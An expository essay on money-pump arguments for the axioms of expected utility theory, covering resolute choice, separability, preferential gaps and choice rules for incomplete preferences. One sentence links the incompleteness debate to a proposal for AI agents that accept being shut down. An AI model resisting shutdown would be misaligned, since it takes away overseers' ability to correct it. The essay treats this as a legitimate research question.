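McClennen argues that the resolute gambler does better than the sophisticated one by standards they share. Both want the 1/3 chance of $3M, but only the sophisticated one pays $100 for it. Even at the later node, with the $1M on offer, the gambler would rather have the coin toss than the coin toss minus $100. So at both the earlier and later nodes, she prefers the result of being resolute to that of being sophisticated. McClennen describes resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

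In his example, which comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She is first offered a 34% chance of $2,401, with $1 if she loses. If she declines, she has a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would choose the $2,400, so declining would give her only a 34% chance of $2,400. She accepts the first offer because it is $1 better whatever happens. The resolute chooser declines and takes the gamble if she reaches it, which gives her the 33% chance of $2,500 that both choosers ranked highest.

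The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra model an agent as a series of players, one at each node of the decision tree, each looking after their own interests. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, answers that these players are parts of one mind and can't hide their intentions from each other, which should make it easier for them to cooperate. But he grants that it isn't obvious why the self at one node should care about the rest of the tree, so he proposes letting each later self veto any plan that falls short of the best it could do by more than a fixed amount.

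On those terms, the gambler might not keep to her plan. Resoluteness saves her $100, but at the later node she has to turn down a million dollars in favor of a coin toss. If she much prefers the million, her later self will reject the plan.

### Risks already borne

Howard Raiffa gave a well-known argument for separability in 1968. An agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If it is orange, they get some prize Q. If it is white, they choose between $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what Q was, and whether it should differ from the choice the agent would have announced before the draw. Anyone who answers no to both questions, as is tempting, can't have Allais's preferences.

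Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers yes to the first question and no to the second. In his view, a risk that someone bore but that did not come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. The agent should therefore keep considering the whole original prospect. After a white ball, if Q was $1M, she compares a certain $1M with Allais's gamble 2 and takes the certain $1M. If Q was nothing, she compares an 11% chance of $1M with a 10% chance of $5M and chooses the latter. Her later choices always match her earlier ones, leaving no inconsistency to exploit.

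Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. This preference conflicts with expected utility theory, according to which a toss between two equally good results is as good as either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks her to toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If only what lies ahead matters, he is right, and he could make the same request every time he lost. His mother refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

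Once the coin has been tossed, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, so she is neither acting against a preference nor honouring a plan. McClennen's resolute chooser needn't have any such preference, because she acts on the plan. Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's accounts as substantially equivalent, and in trees like the gambler's they do lead to the same behaviour. But they differ in the case of Mr. S. and his three job offers. McClennen's approach lets him plan to refuse every offer. Machina's doesn't help him, because he has borne no risks and his preferences are cyclic, so he has no overall ranking for his later choices to inherit.

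### Does separability assume what is in dispute?

Machina and McClennen both object to money pumps that rely on separability. Someone who rejects independence believes that the value of a coin toss can depend on what she would have got if chance had gone differently. Under separability, she must ignore that alternative once chance has ruled it out. So such a pump may show only that people with non-separable preferences get into trouble if they choose as though their preferences were separable.

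*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains clearly that an agent who keeps dynamic consistency but drops separability can violate independence without being exploitable. Its main example, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, is less convincing. When bets multiply her wealth, she should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an expected utility rule. Her utility function changes with the kind of bets she faces, but she satisfies independence for bets of any one kind.

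The complaint about separability seems half right. Separability is a different claim from independence, and it has some appeal of its own. An agent may sensibly want to limit her total risk before the draw, when a loss is still possible, but after the draw that loss isn't going to happen. Machina's word "consumed" suggests a comparison with food, since what people want for dinner depends on what they had for lunch. But they did eat lunch, whereas the gambler who gets to choose never suffered the bad outcome. The mother's case is more persuasive because the toss gave Benjamin a fair chance, and that remains true afterwards. It is hard to name anything similar that the gambler keeps from having faced a one-in-three risk of getting nothing.

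### Acting against one's preference

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks plausible only until someone spells it out. What exactly is going on at the later node, when the gambler has a million dollars in front of her and a plan to refuse it? He distinguishes several readings. (One of them, keeping to a plan only while one does not prefer to leave it, can't help the gambler, who does prefer to leave hers. It matters for completeness.)

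Taken literally, resolute choice means that the gambler still prefers the million and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so if she would rather deviate, all things considered, it is irrational not to. McClennen can say that following the plan is better than paying $100, and that was a good reason to adopt it. But by the later node, the alternative to following the plan has changed from paying $100 to taking a million dollars.

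The best answer is that acting rationally doesn't always mean acting on one's current preference. Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) develops this answer by asking what the agent's ends are. If her ends are outcomes, and she values prospects only as means to them, then it is irrational to pay $100 and be worse off in every state. But in that case her preference for the million over the coin toss gives her no independent reason to take the million, and she can refuse it without acting against her ends. If she instead values prospects in their own right, she will take the million if she gets the chance, and will pay to avoid the offer. But nobody can show that this is irrational, since it serves the ends she has at each node. Thoma concludes that the case for separability fails either way, and seems to work only if we switch between the two views of her ends.

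Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, a discussion of Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well*, adds a rule that works even for cyclic preferences. A series of choices must never foreseeably end in a covered option, where X *covers* Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything she prefers Y to. For Mr. S., A covers A− because he prefers A to A− and to B, the only option he prefers A− to. So he may not end up with A−, even if avoiding it means refusing something he prefers along the way. This is less strange than it sounds, because he would also have to pick one option while preferring another if someone offered him all of them at once.

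The rule also helps the gambler. A 1/3 chance of $3M covers both the same gamble minus $100 and a 2/3 chance of $1M, so the rule requires her to keep the coin toss.

Gustafsson points out that such a rule is useless to an agent who applies it separately at each node, because by the last node of the standard pump A is no longer available and nothing covers A−. The rule has to govern the whole series of choices. Many decision theorists deny that rationality places requirements on a series of choices, holding that it applies only to an agent at a single time. Gustafsson cannot easily agree with them, because his own premise against paying for what one could keep for free compares the agent's behaviour with a plan that may take several choices to carry out.

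### Changing one's mind, or tying one's hands

Perhaps adopting the plan changes what the gambler wants, so that she prefers the coin toss when the offer comes. Gustafsson replies that if she must give up her preferences to escape, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that changing one's preferences is an option the original tree doesn't contain. We could add it at a price high enough to deter her, and she would then face the original problem again.

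A defender of resolute choice can answer Gustafsson's objection by borrowing from Machina. The gambler has always preferred the million when there was no other risk, and the coin toss when it came with a one-in-three risk of nothing. She still has both preferences, so she hasn't revised anything. But this answer depends on rejecting separability again, so it is no stronger than the case for counting risks already borne.

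Or perhaps the plan binds her, so that she can no longer accept the million. Gustafsson finds this account of ability implausible, since people can break their plans. If she had some device for binding herself, it would be another addition to the decision tree. Etchart-Vincent says the same about precommitment in general, using the example of someone who wants to drink for a while and then stop, but can do so only with outside help. The help gives that person an option they didn't have before.

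It seems better to say that the gambler can take the million but won't. Backward induction already treats an agent's predictable choices as settled while leaving the other moves in the decision tree. A known habit of keeping plans could presumably play the same part as a known preference. Gustafsson would then ask what makes the habit rational, and the idea of being bound doesn't help answer that.

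### A preference for steadfastness

On another reading, the gambler wants the million but wants more strongly to be someone who sticks to her plans. McClennen's reasons for keeping a resolve could support such a desire. According to Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argues that planning saves scarce resources, which the agent values both when she plans and when she acts, and that conflict between her earlier and later selves harms her.

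Gustafsson replies that if she cares about steadfastness, that concern belongs in her overall preferences. The axioms apply to those preferences, so a separate second-order preference adds nothing.

Piper's view suggests a solution, though McClennen resisted it. She argues that his theory justifies resolute choice even when it saves nothing and prevents no conflict, which makes it less a useful policy than what Kant would call a law of rationality. A defender who agrees can leave steadfastness out of the agent's preferences, but can no longer say that the point of being resolute is to save the $100.

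### Plans as part of the outcome

If the gambler's overall preferences should include her steadfastness, we can describe her options in terms of whether she keeps to her plan. She then compares tossing the coin as planned with breaking her plan to take a million dollars, and she prefers the toss. She acts on her present preference, and she could have done otherwise.

Gustafsson objects that the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and that having once decided something is not in itself a reason to do it. He makes the point about Mr. S., who planned in the Upfront pump to refuse every offer and keep A. At the last node, Mr. S. prefers C to A, and even when he made the plan, he preferred that he would choose C over A at that node. The objection is good against Mr. S. but weaker against the gambler. When she made her plan, she wanted her later self to refuse the million, because she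 preferred a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M.

An agent might simply care about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson calls this a concern with sunk costs, because at the last node of the standard pump Mr. S. can no longer have A for free and so has no reason to mind being pumped. In the Upfront pump, Mr. S. pays first, when nothing is yet sunk. Gustafsson argues that Mr. S. knows he would go on to take B, so he should already count A as lost. This is harder to accept, because Gustafsson treats A as available when he accuses Mr. S. of paying for what he could have kept, but as good as lost when he says Mr. S. shouldn't mind paying. Gustafsson can answer that Mr. S.'s own preferences make A unavailable, but a defender of resolute choice denies that preferences determine what Mr. S. will do.

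This exchange rests on a dilemma about how finely to describe outcomes. Suppose the gambler thinks that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just getting nothing. If we count these as different outcomes, her preferences can fit expected utility theory. But with fine enough descriptions, anyone's preferences can, so Gustafsson counts only differences that a rational agent may care about. This limit is a substantive claim about what it is rational to care about, and he acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory. It also means that a money pump can't settle whether it is rational to care about kept plans or fair tosses, because we need to answer that before we can draw the decision tree.

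In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case from the economist Peter Diamond that resembles Machina's. An official can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin. If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the good, all three options have equally good outcomes however the coin lands. But the toss also gives each man a half chance. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself, so an even split of the chances has value. They argue that someone who values chances this way can violate the separability conditions of expected utility theory without being dynamically inconsistent. They leave open whether to include chances in the descriptions of outcomes or to give up the principle that options with equally good outcomes in every state are equally good.

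Describing outcomes more finely creates a problem for critics of independence, because an agent who satisfies the axiom once we redescribe her outcomes is no longer a counterexample to it. Thoma also points out that we can imagine someone who cares only about money in her outcomes and still has Allais's preferences. Redescription can't help her, so unless the risks she has already borne count, her defenders have to say that she may rationally refuse the million when she would rather have it.

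## Whether a money pump can show that preferences must be complete

The gambler can keep to her plan only by refusing a million dollars that she would rather have. But someone with no preference between her options can stick to a plan without ever turning down something she prefers. This makes it harder to defend completeness than independence with a money pump.

### Gaps and ties

Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* gives the example of a graduate who has no preference between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If she were indifferent between them, raising the lawyer's salary by $500 a year should make her prefer law. But she may still have no preference between the two careers, even though she prefers law with the rise to law without it. In that case she has a *preferential gap*, meaning that she doesn't find either career at least as preferable as the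 other. We can write this as law ∥ clarinet.

No utility function fits these attitudes. The clarinet would need the same utility as law both with and without the rise, so the two law jobs would have to be equally good.

The test isn't conclusive by itself. The graduate might be indifferent between law and the clarinet both before and after the rise, in which case her indifference isn't transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions of rationality under which arguments like this one reveal incompleteness. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap is insensitive to some small souring and that indifference isn't. He needs some such difference, because relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps wouldn't make her any easier to exploit.

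Gustafsson also makes the substantive assumption that insensitivity is symmetrical. If the graduate's gap remains after a small cut in the lawyer's pay, it also remains after some small cut in the clarinettist's. This seems right for careers but is less clear for someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, since nobody can charge a fee to a person who never exists. He excludes such cases on the grounds that non-existence isn't a possible outcome of any decision the agent might face.

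### A pump that might not pump

Let A be the law job, B the clarinet job, and A− the law job minus a $100 fee. The graduate holds A, and a recruiter makes two offers, which she knows about in advance:

1. He offers B in exchange for A. If she refuses, she keeps A.
2. If she accepts, he offers A− in exchange for B.

She prefers neither A to B nor B to A−, so she might accept both offers in turn and end up with her original job and $100 less.

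But she could also stop at B, in which case the recruiter has only swapped one job for another. Mr. S. prefers to pay at every step because his preferences are cyclic, whereas the graduate's preferences only permit her to keep trading. Gustafsson, who credits this pump to Ruth Chang, calls it "non-forcing" and agrees that it is a poor way to make money. A variant from Hammond has the same weakness. The graduate first chooses between two moves, one leading to a choice between A− and B and the other to a choice between B− and A. Whichever move she makes, she risks ending up with a soured version of a job she passed up, but her preferences don't require her to choose it.

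### The precaution principle

To turn the risk into a certainty, Gustafsson argues that a rational graduate would never accept the first offer. His argument has four premises:

- Swapping A for B and then B for A−, knowing what is on offer, is an irrational sequence of choices.
- If someone's beliefs and preferences are rational and she makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of the choices was irrational.
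- By separability, only the options she can still reach matter to what she may rationally choose.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact goes on to do.

Suppose the graduate makes both swaps, and one of them was irrational. It must have been the first, because by the second swap A was no longer available, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. The rationality of the first swap can't depend on what she did next, so it would have been irrational even if she had stopped at B.

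Suppose an agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. The general principle is that she must take X now unless she prefers Y to the soured X. Gustafsson also gives a looser argument for a broader principle, on the grounds that moving on has a possible downside and no possible upside, so a careful agent does not move on.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The principle protects the graduate from the first pump, since it tells her to keep A. But the recruiter can exploit her caution. Let A−− be the law job minus $200, and B− the clarinet job minus $100. She starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

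1. He offers A− for A.
2. If she refuses, he offers A−− for A.
3. If she refuses again, he offers B for A.
4. If she refuses a third time, she chooses between keeping A and swapping it for B−.

The fees are small enough that she has no preference between any version of the law job and any version of the clarinet job.

At the last node she might choose either A or B−. Refusing B at node 3 could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to B, so the precaution principle requires her to take B. This means that at node 2 she is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and she might choose either. Refusing A− at node 1 could therefore leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to A−. By the same principle, she takes A− and pays $100, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every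 offer.

As in the Upfront pump, Gustafsson doesn't assume that the graduate would trust herself after an irrational choice. He needs an extra step here because she might also rationally refuse at node 2. If she could rationally reach all four nodes, she would be required to take B at node 3, so she couldn't rationally reach node 4 after all. If she could rationally reach node 3 but not node 4, she would take B at node 3, and the reasoning above would make it irrational to refuse the first offer. If she could rationally reach node 2 but no further, she would have to take A−− there, so she would do better to take A− at node 1. In every case, she pays at node 1.

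A graduate who chose myopically would do better. She would refuse A− and A−−, because she prefers A to both. She could still make the mistake of refusing B and then taking B−, but nothing would force her to. The pump works only against a graduate who guards against her own later choices, so the case for completeness is no stronger than the case for the precaution principle.

### Remembering what one turned down

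An obvious way out for the graduate is to refuse every offer and keep A. This plan never requires her to act against a preference, because she prefers A to both soured law jobs and doesn't prefer either clarinet job to A. It takes a much weaker kind of resoluteness than the gambler needs, since she keeps to the plan only while she doesn't prefer to leave it.

Elliott Thornley proposed a general rule of this kind in 2023, which forbids choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. In the simple pump, a graduate who has given up A for B may not then take A−, so she stays with B. In the Precaution pump, she may not take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, and she has no reason to pay $100 to avoid either.

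Thornley argues that the rule never makes a foresighted agent act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she has turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The rule would make her act against her preferences only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and left her with Z, when she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. Everything she could reach by turning down X would be worse than X, so with foresight she would have taken X.

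If we treat the rule as a requirement of rationality, it violates separability by forbidding A− because of an option that is no longer available. Gustafsson objects that A is by then a sunk cost. Only her preference between A− and B should matter, and she has none. She also wouldn't regret choosing A− over B, since she doesn't prefer B. If she regrets anything, it should be giving up A.

The charge of honouring sunk costs is less damaging here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she would have enjoyed more, whereas the graduate gives up nothing she prefers. She has to settle the choice between A− and B somehow, and settling it by what she turned down earlier guarantees that she never ends up with A− when she could have had A. Gustafsson can reply that this shows the habit is useful but doesn't show that choosing otherwise is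 irrational, and his derivation requires only that choosing A− wouldn't be irrational.

But then his principle forbids the graduate to swap A for B even if she is certain that she would stop at B, because the derivation doesn't depend on what she believes. This is odd, since with that certainty she is in effect choosing between law and the clarinet, and she doesn't prefer law. Gustafsson suspects that people find this puzzling because they think it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule, a view that is incompatible with separability. But she can accept that taking A− would be rational and still know that she won't take it.

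She might then take A− after all. Rabinowicz raised a case of this sort against the premise that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. An agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B, and is confident that she would stop at B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second, but the two swaps together leave her worse off on both. Gustafsson answers that if each choice in the sequence were rational, a ban on the sequence couldn't guide her at any moment. He may be right about that, but a critic can reply that the sequence wasn't irrational and that she mispredicted what she would do. This reply seems at least as plausible as forbidding her to take a job she has no objection to.

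### A choice rule for incomplete preferences

Thornley's rule depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't prevent a different kind of loss. Suppose a graduate with a job in law would be offered law with a pay rise if she first swapped to the clarinet. The rule allows her to keep her original job because she hasn't yet turned down anything better, but she then ends up with less than she could have had.

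*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers a rule that covers both problems. The rule builds on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), in which the agent rules out every option she likes less than some other option. She then rules out any remaining option if she is indifferent between it and one already ruled out. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that, among the plans still acceptable, the agent must pick one that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. This condition only breaks ties, so it never requires her to choose against a preference.

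Petersen's results require only *Suzumura consistency*, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. If the agent knows the decision tree and it contains no chance events, she never ends up with an outcome worse than another she could have reached, whether she makes a fresh plan at every node or uses backward induction.

When there are chance events, an agent who plans afresh at every node is still safe if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. Petersen can drop that restriction by using backward induction, but then needs a way to handle ties. Petersen borrows one from Rabinowicz, which is to work out what would follow from each way of resolving a tie and then compare the results. Rabinowicz proposed that an agent should follow a plan unless she has "a positive reason for deviation", and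 a preferential gap isn't such a reason.

Petersen also proves that, without chance events, no pump can force a loss on an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences, even a myopic one. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, because the graduate in Gustafsson's pump is forced to pay by the precaution principle, which Petersen's agents don't follow.

### Do the gaps last?

An agent might avoid every pump and still have reason to get rid of her gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that she does, using the example of two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities for three toppings are:

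| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David can each veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. If they hold mushroom, John vetoes a trade for anchovy, and if they hold anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. So they never go from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, though both would prefer the result to mushroom.

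John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto on the first trade with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with another. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which closes the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with such gaps has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences.

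The exchange arose over Thornley's proposal to build AI agents that accept being shut down, which relies on their having incomplete preferences.

But John and David accept a trade only if both prefer what they would get immediately, even though they plan ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that the setup fits cases where a designer or evolution shapes a myopic agent's preferences. It doesn't fit an agent who follows Petersen's rule, because if she knows that anchovy leads to pepperoni, she won't settle for mushroom and needs no contract.

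Petersen thinks that following the rule doesn't complete the agent's preferences, and likens her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. Wentworth objected that the agent still completes her preferences, only at the start, since after picking a plan she behaves as if they were complete. Petersen replied that she might pick differently if she faced the same options again, which someone with a strict preference wouldn't do.

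Wentworth's point matters for predicting what an agent will do once she has a plan, but it does less to support the claim that rationality requires completeness. The mule gets its hay and has lost nothing by being unable to compare hay with water.

Offers that the agent never imagined cause more trouble. A graduate who gave up law for the clarinet, and is then unexpectedly offered a return to law at lower pay, must refuse to avoid choosing something worse than what she gave up. The gap in her preferences between the two careers no longer affects that choice. Petersen shows that there are limits to how far gaps lose their effect in this way, at least without chance events. If preferences are transitive, the agent may still choose freely among options she can't compare, as long as none is worse than something else.

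Petersen also derives a minimum number of such options, but only by assuming that comparability is transitive. The graduate's preferences probably violate that assumption. She surely prefers the clarinet to law at starvation wages, and she can compare law at starvation wages with law at full pay, but she can't compare the clarinet with law at full pay.

### Completeness by definition

Hammond's theorem does not allow preferential gaps, because he defines X as at least as preferred as Y if X is acceptable when the agent chooses between the two. The graduate, who finds both careers acceptable, therefore counts as indifferent between them.

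She also finds both options acceptable when she chooses between the clarinet and law with the pay rise, so on Hammond's definition she is indifferent between them. But when she chooses between the two law jobs, she accepts only the one with the pay rise. Her preferences are therefore complete on this definition, but intransitive.

To rule them out, Hammond has to use his argument for transitivity. If the graduate turns down the law job with the pay rise, she may then face a choice between law without the rise and the clarinet. Hammond's consistency premise makes the lower-paid law job acceptable at that point, because it would be acceptable in a fresh choice. This premise is separability again, applied to much the same decision tree as Chang's pump. A graduate who remembers what she turned down will reject it for the same reason as before.

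### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson puts completeness first because his argument for it uses none of the other axioms and his later arguments rely on completeness. He assumes completeness when arguing for transitivity, both of these axioms when arguing for the strong version of independence, and all three when arguing for continuity.

The money pump against cycles of strict preference doesn't depend on completeness. Mr. S. has a strict preference at every step, so gaps elsewhere in his preferences wouldn't protect him from it. The pump against the gambler needs only her two strict preferences, so the argument for the weak version of independence doesn't depend on completeness either.

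The money-pump argument for transitivity does worse. Suppose the graduate finds X at least as preferable as Y, and Y at least as preferable as Z, but has a gap between X and Z. She violates transitivity, but her preferences contain no cycle for an exploiter to use. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete. So it matters how we interpret the choice between law and the clarinet. On a rival interpretation, the graduate's preferences are complete but indeterminate, which means that no fact settles which career she prefers, and her case doesn't violate completeness.

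The argument from gambles over cups of coffee assumes a dominance principle instead of completeness, but it applies only to agents who are indifferent between two options whenever they prefer neither. Bradley accepts that if rational preferences needn't be complete, they needn't be transitive either, and requires only Suzumura consistency. Anyone with Suzumura-consistent preferences could fill in the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking, but Bradley holds that rationality doesn't require them to.
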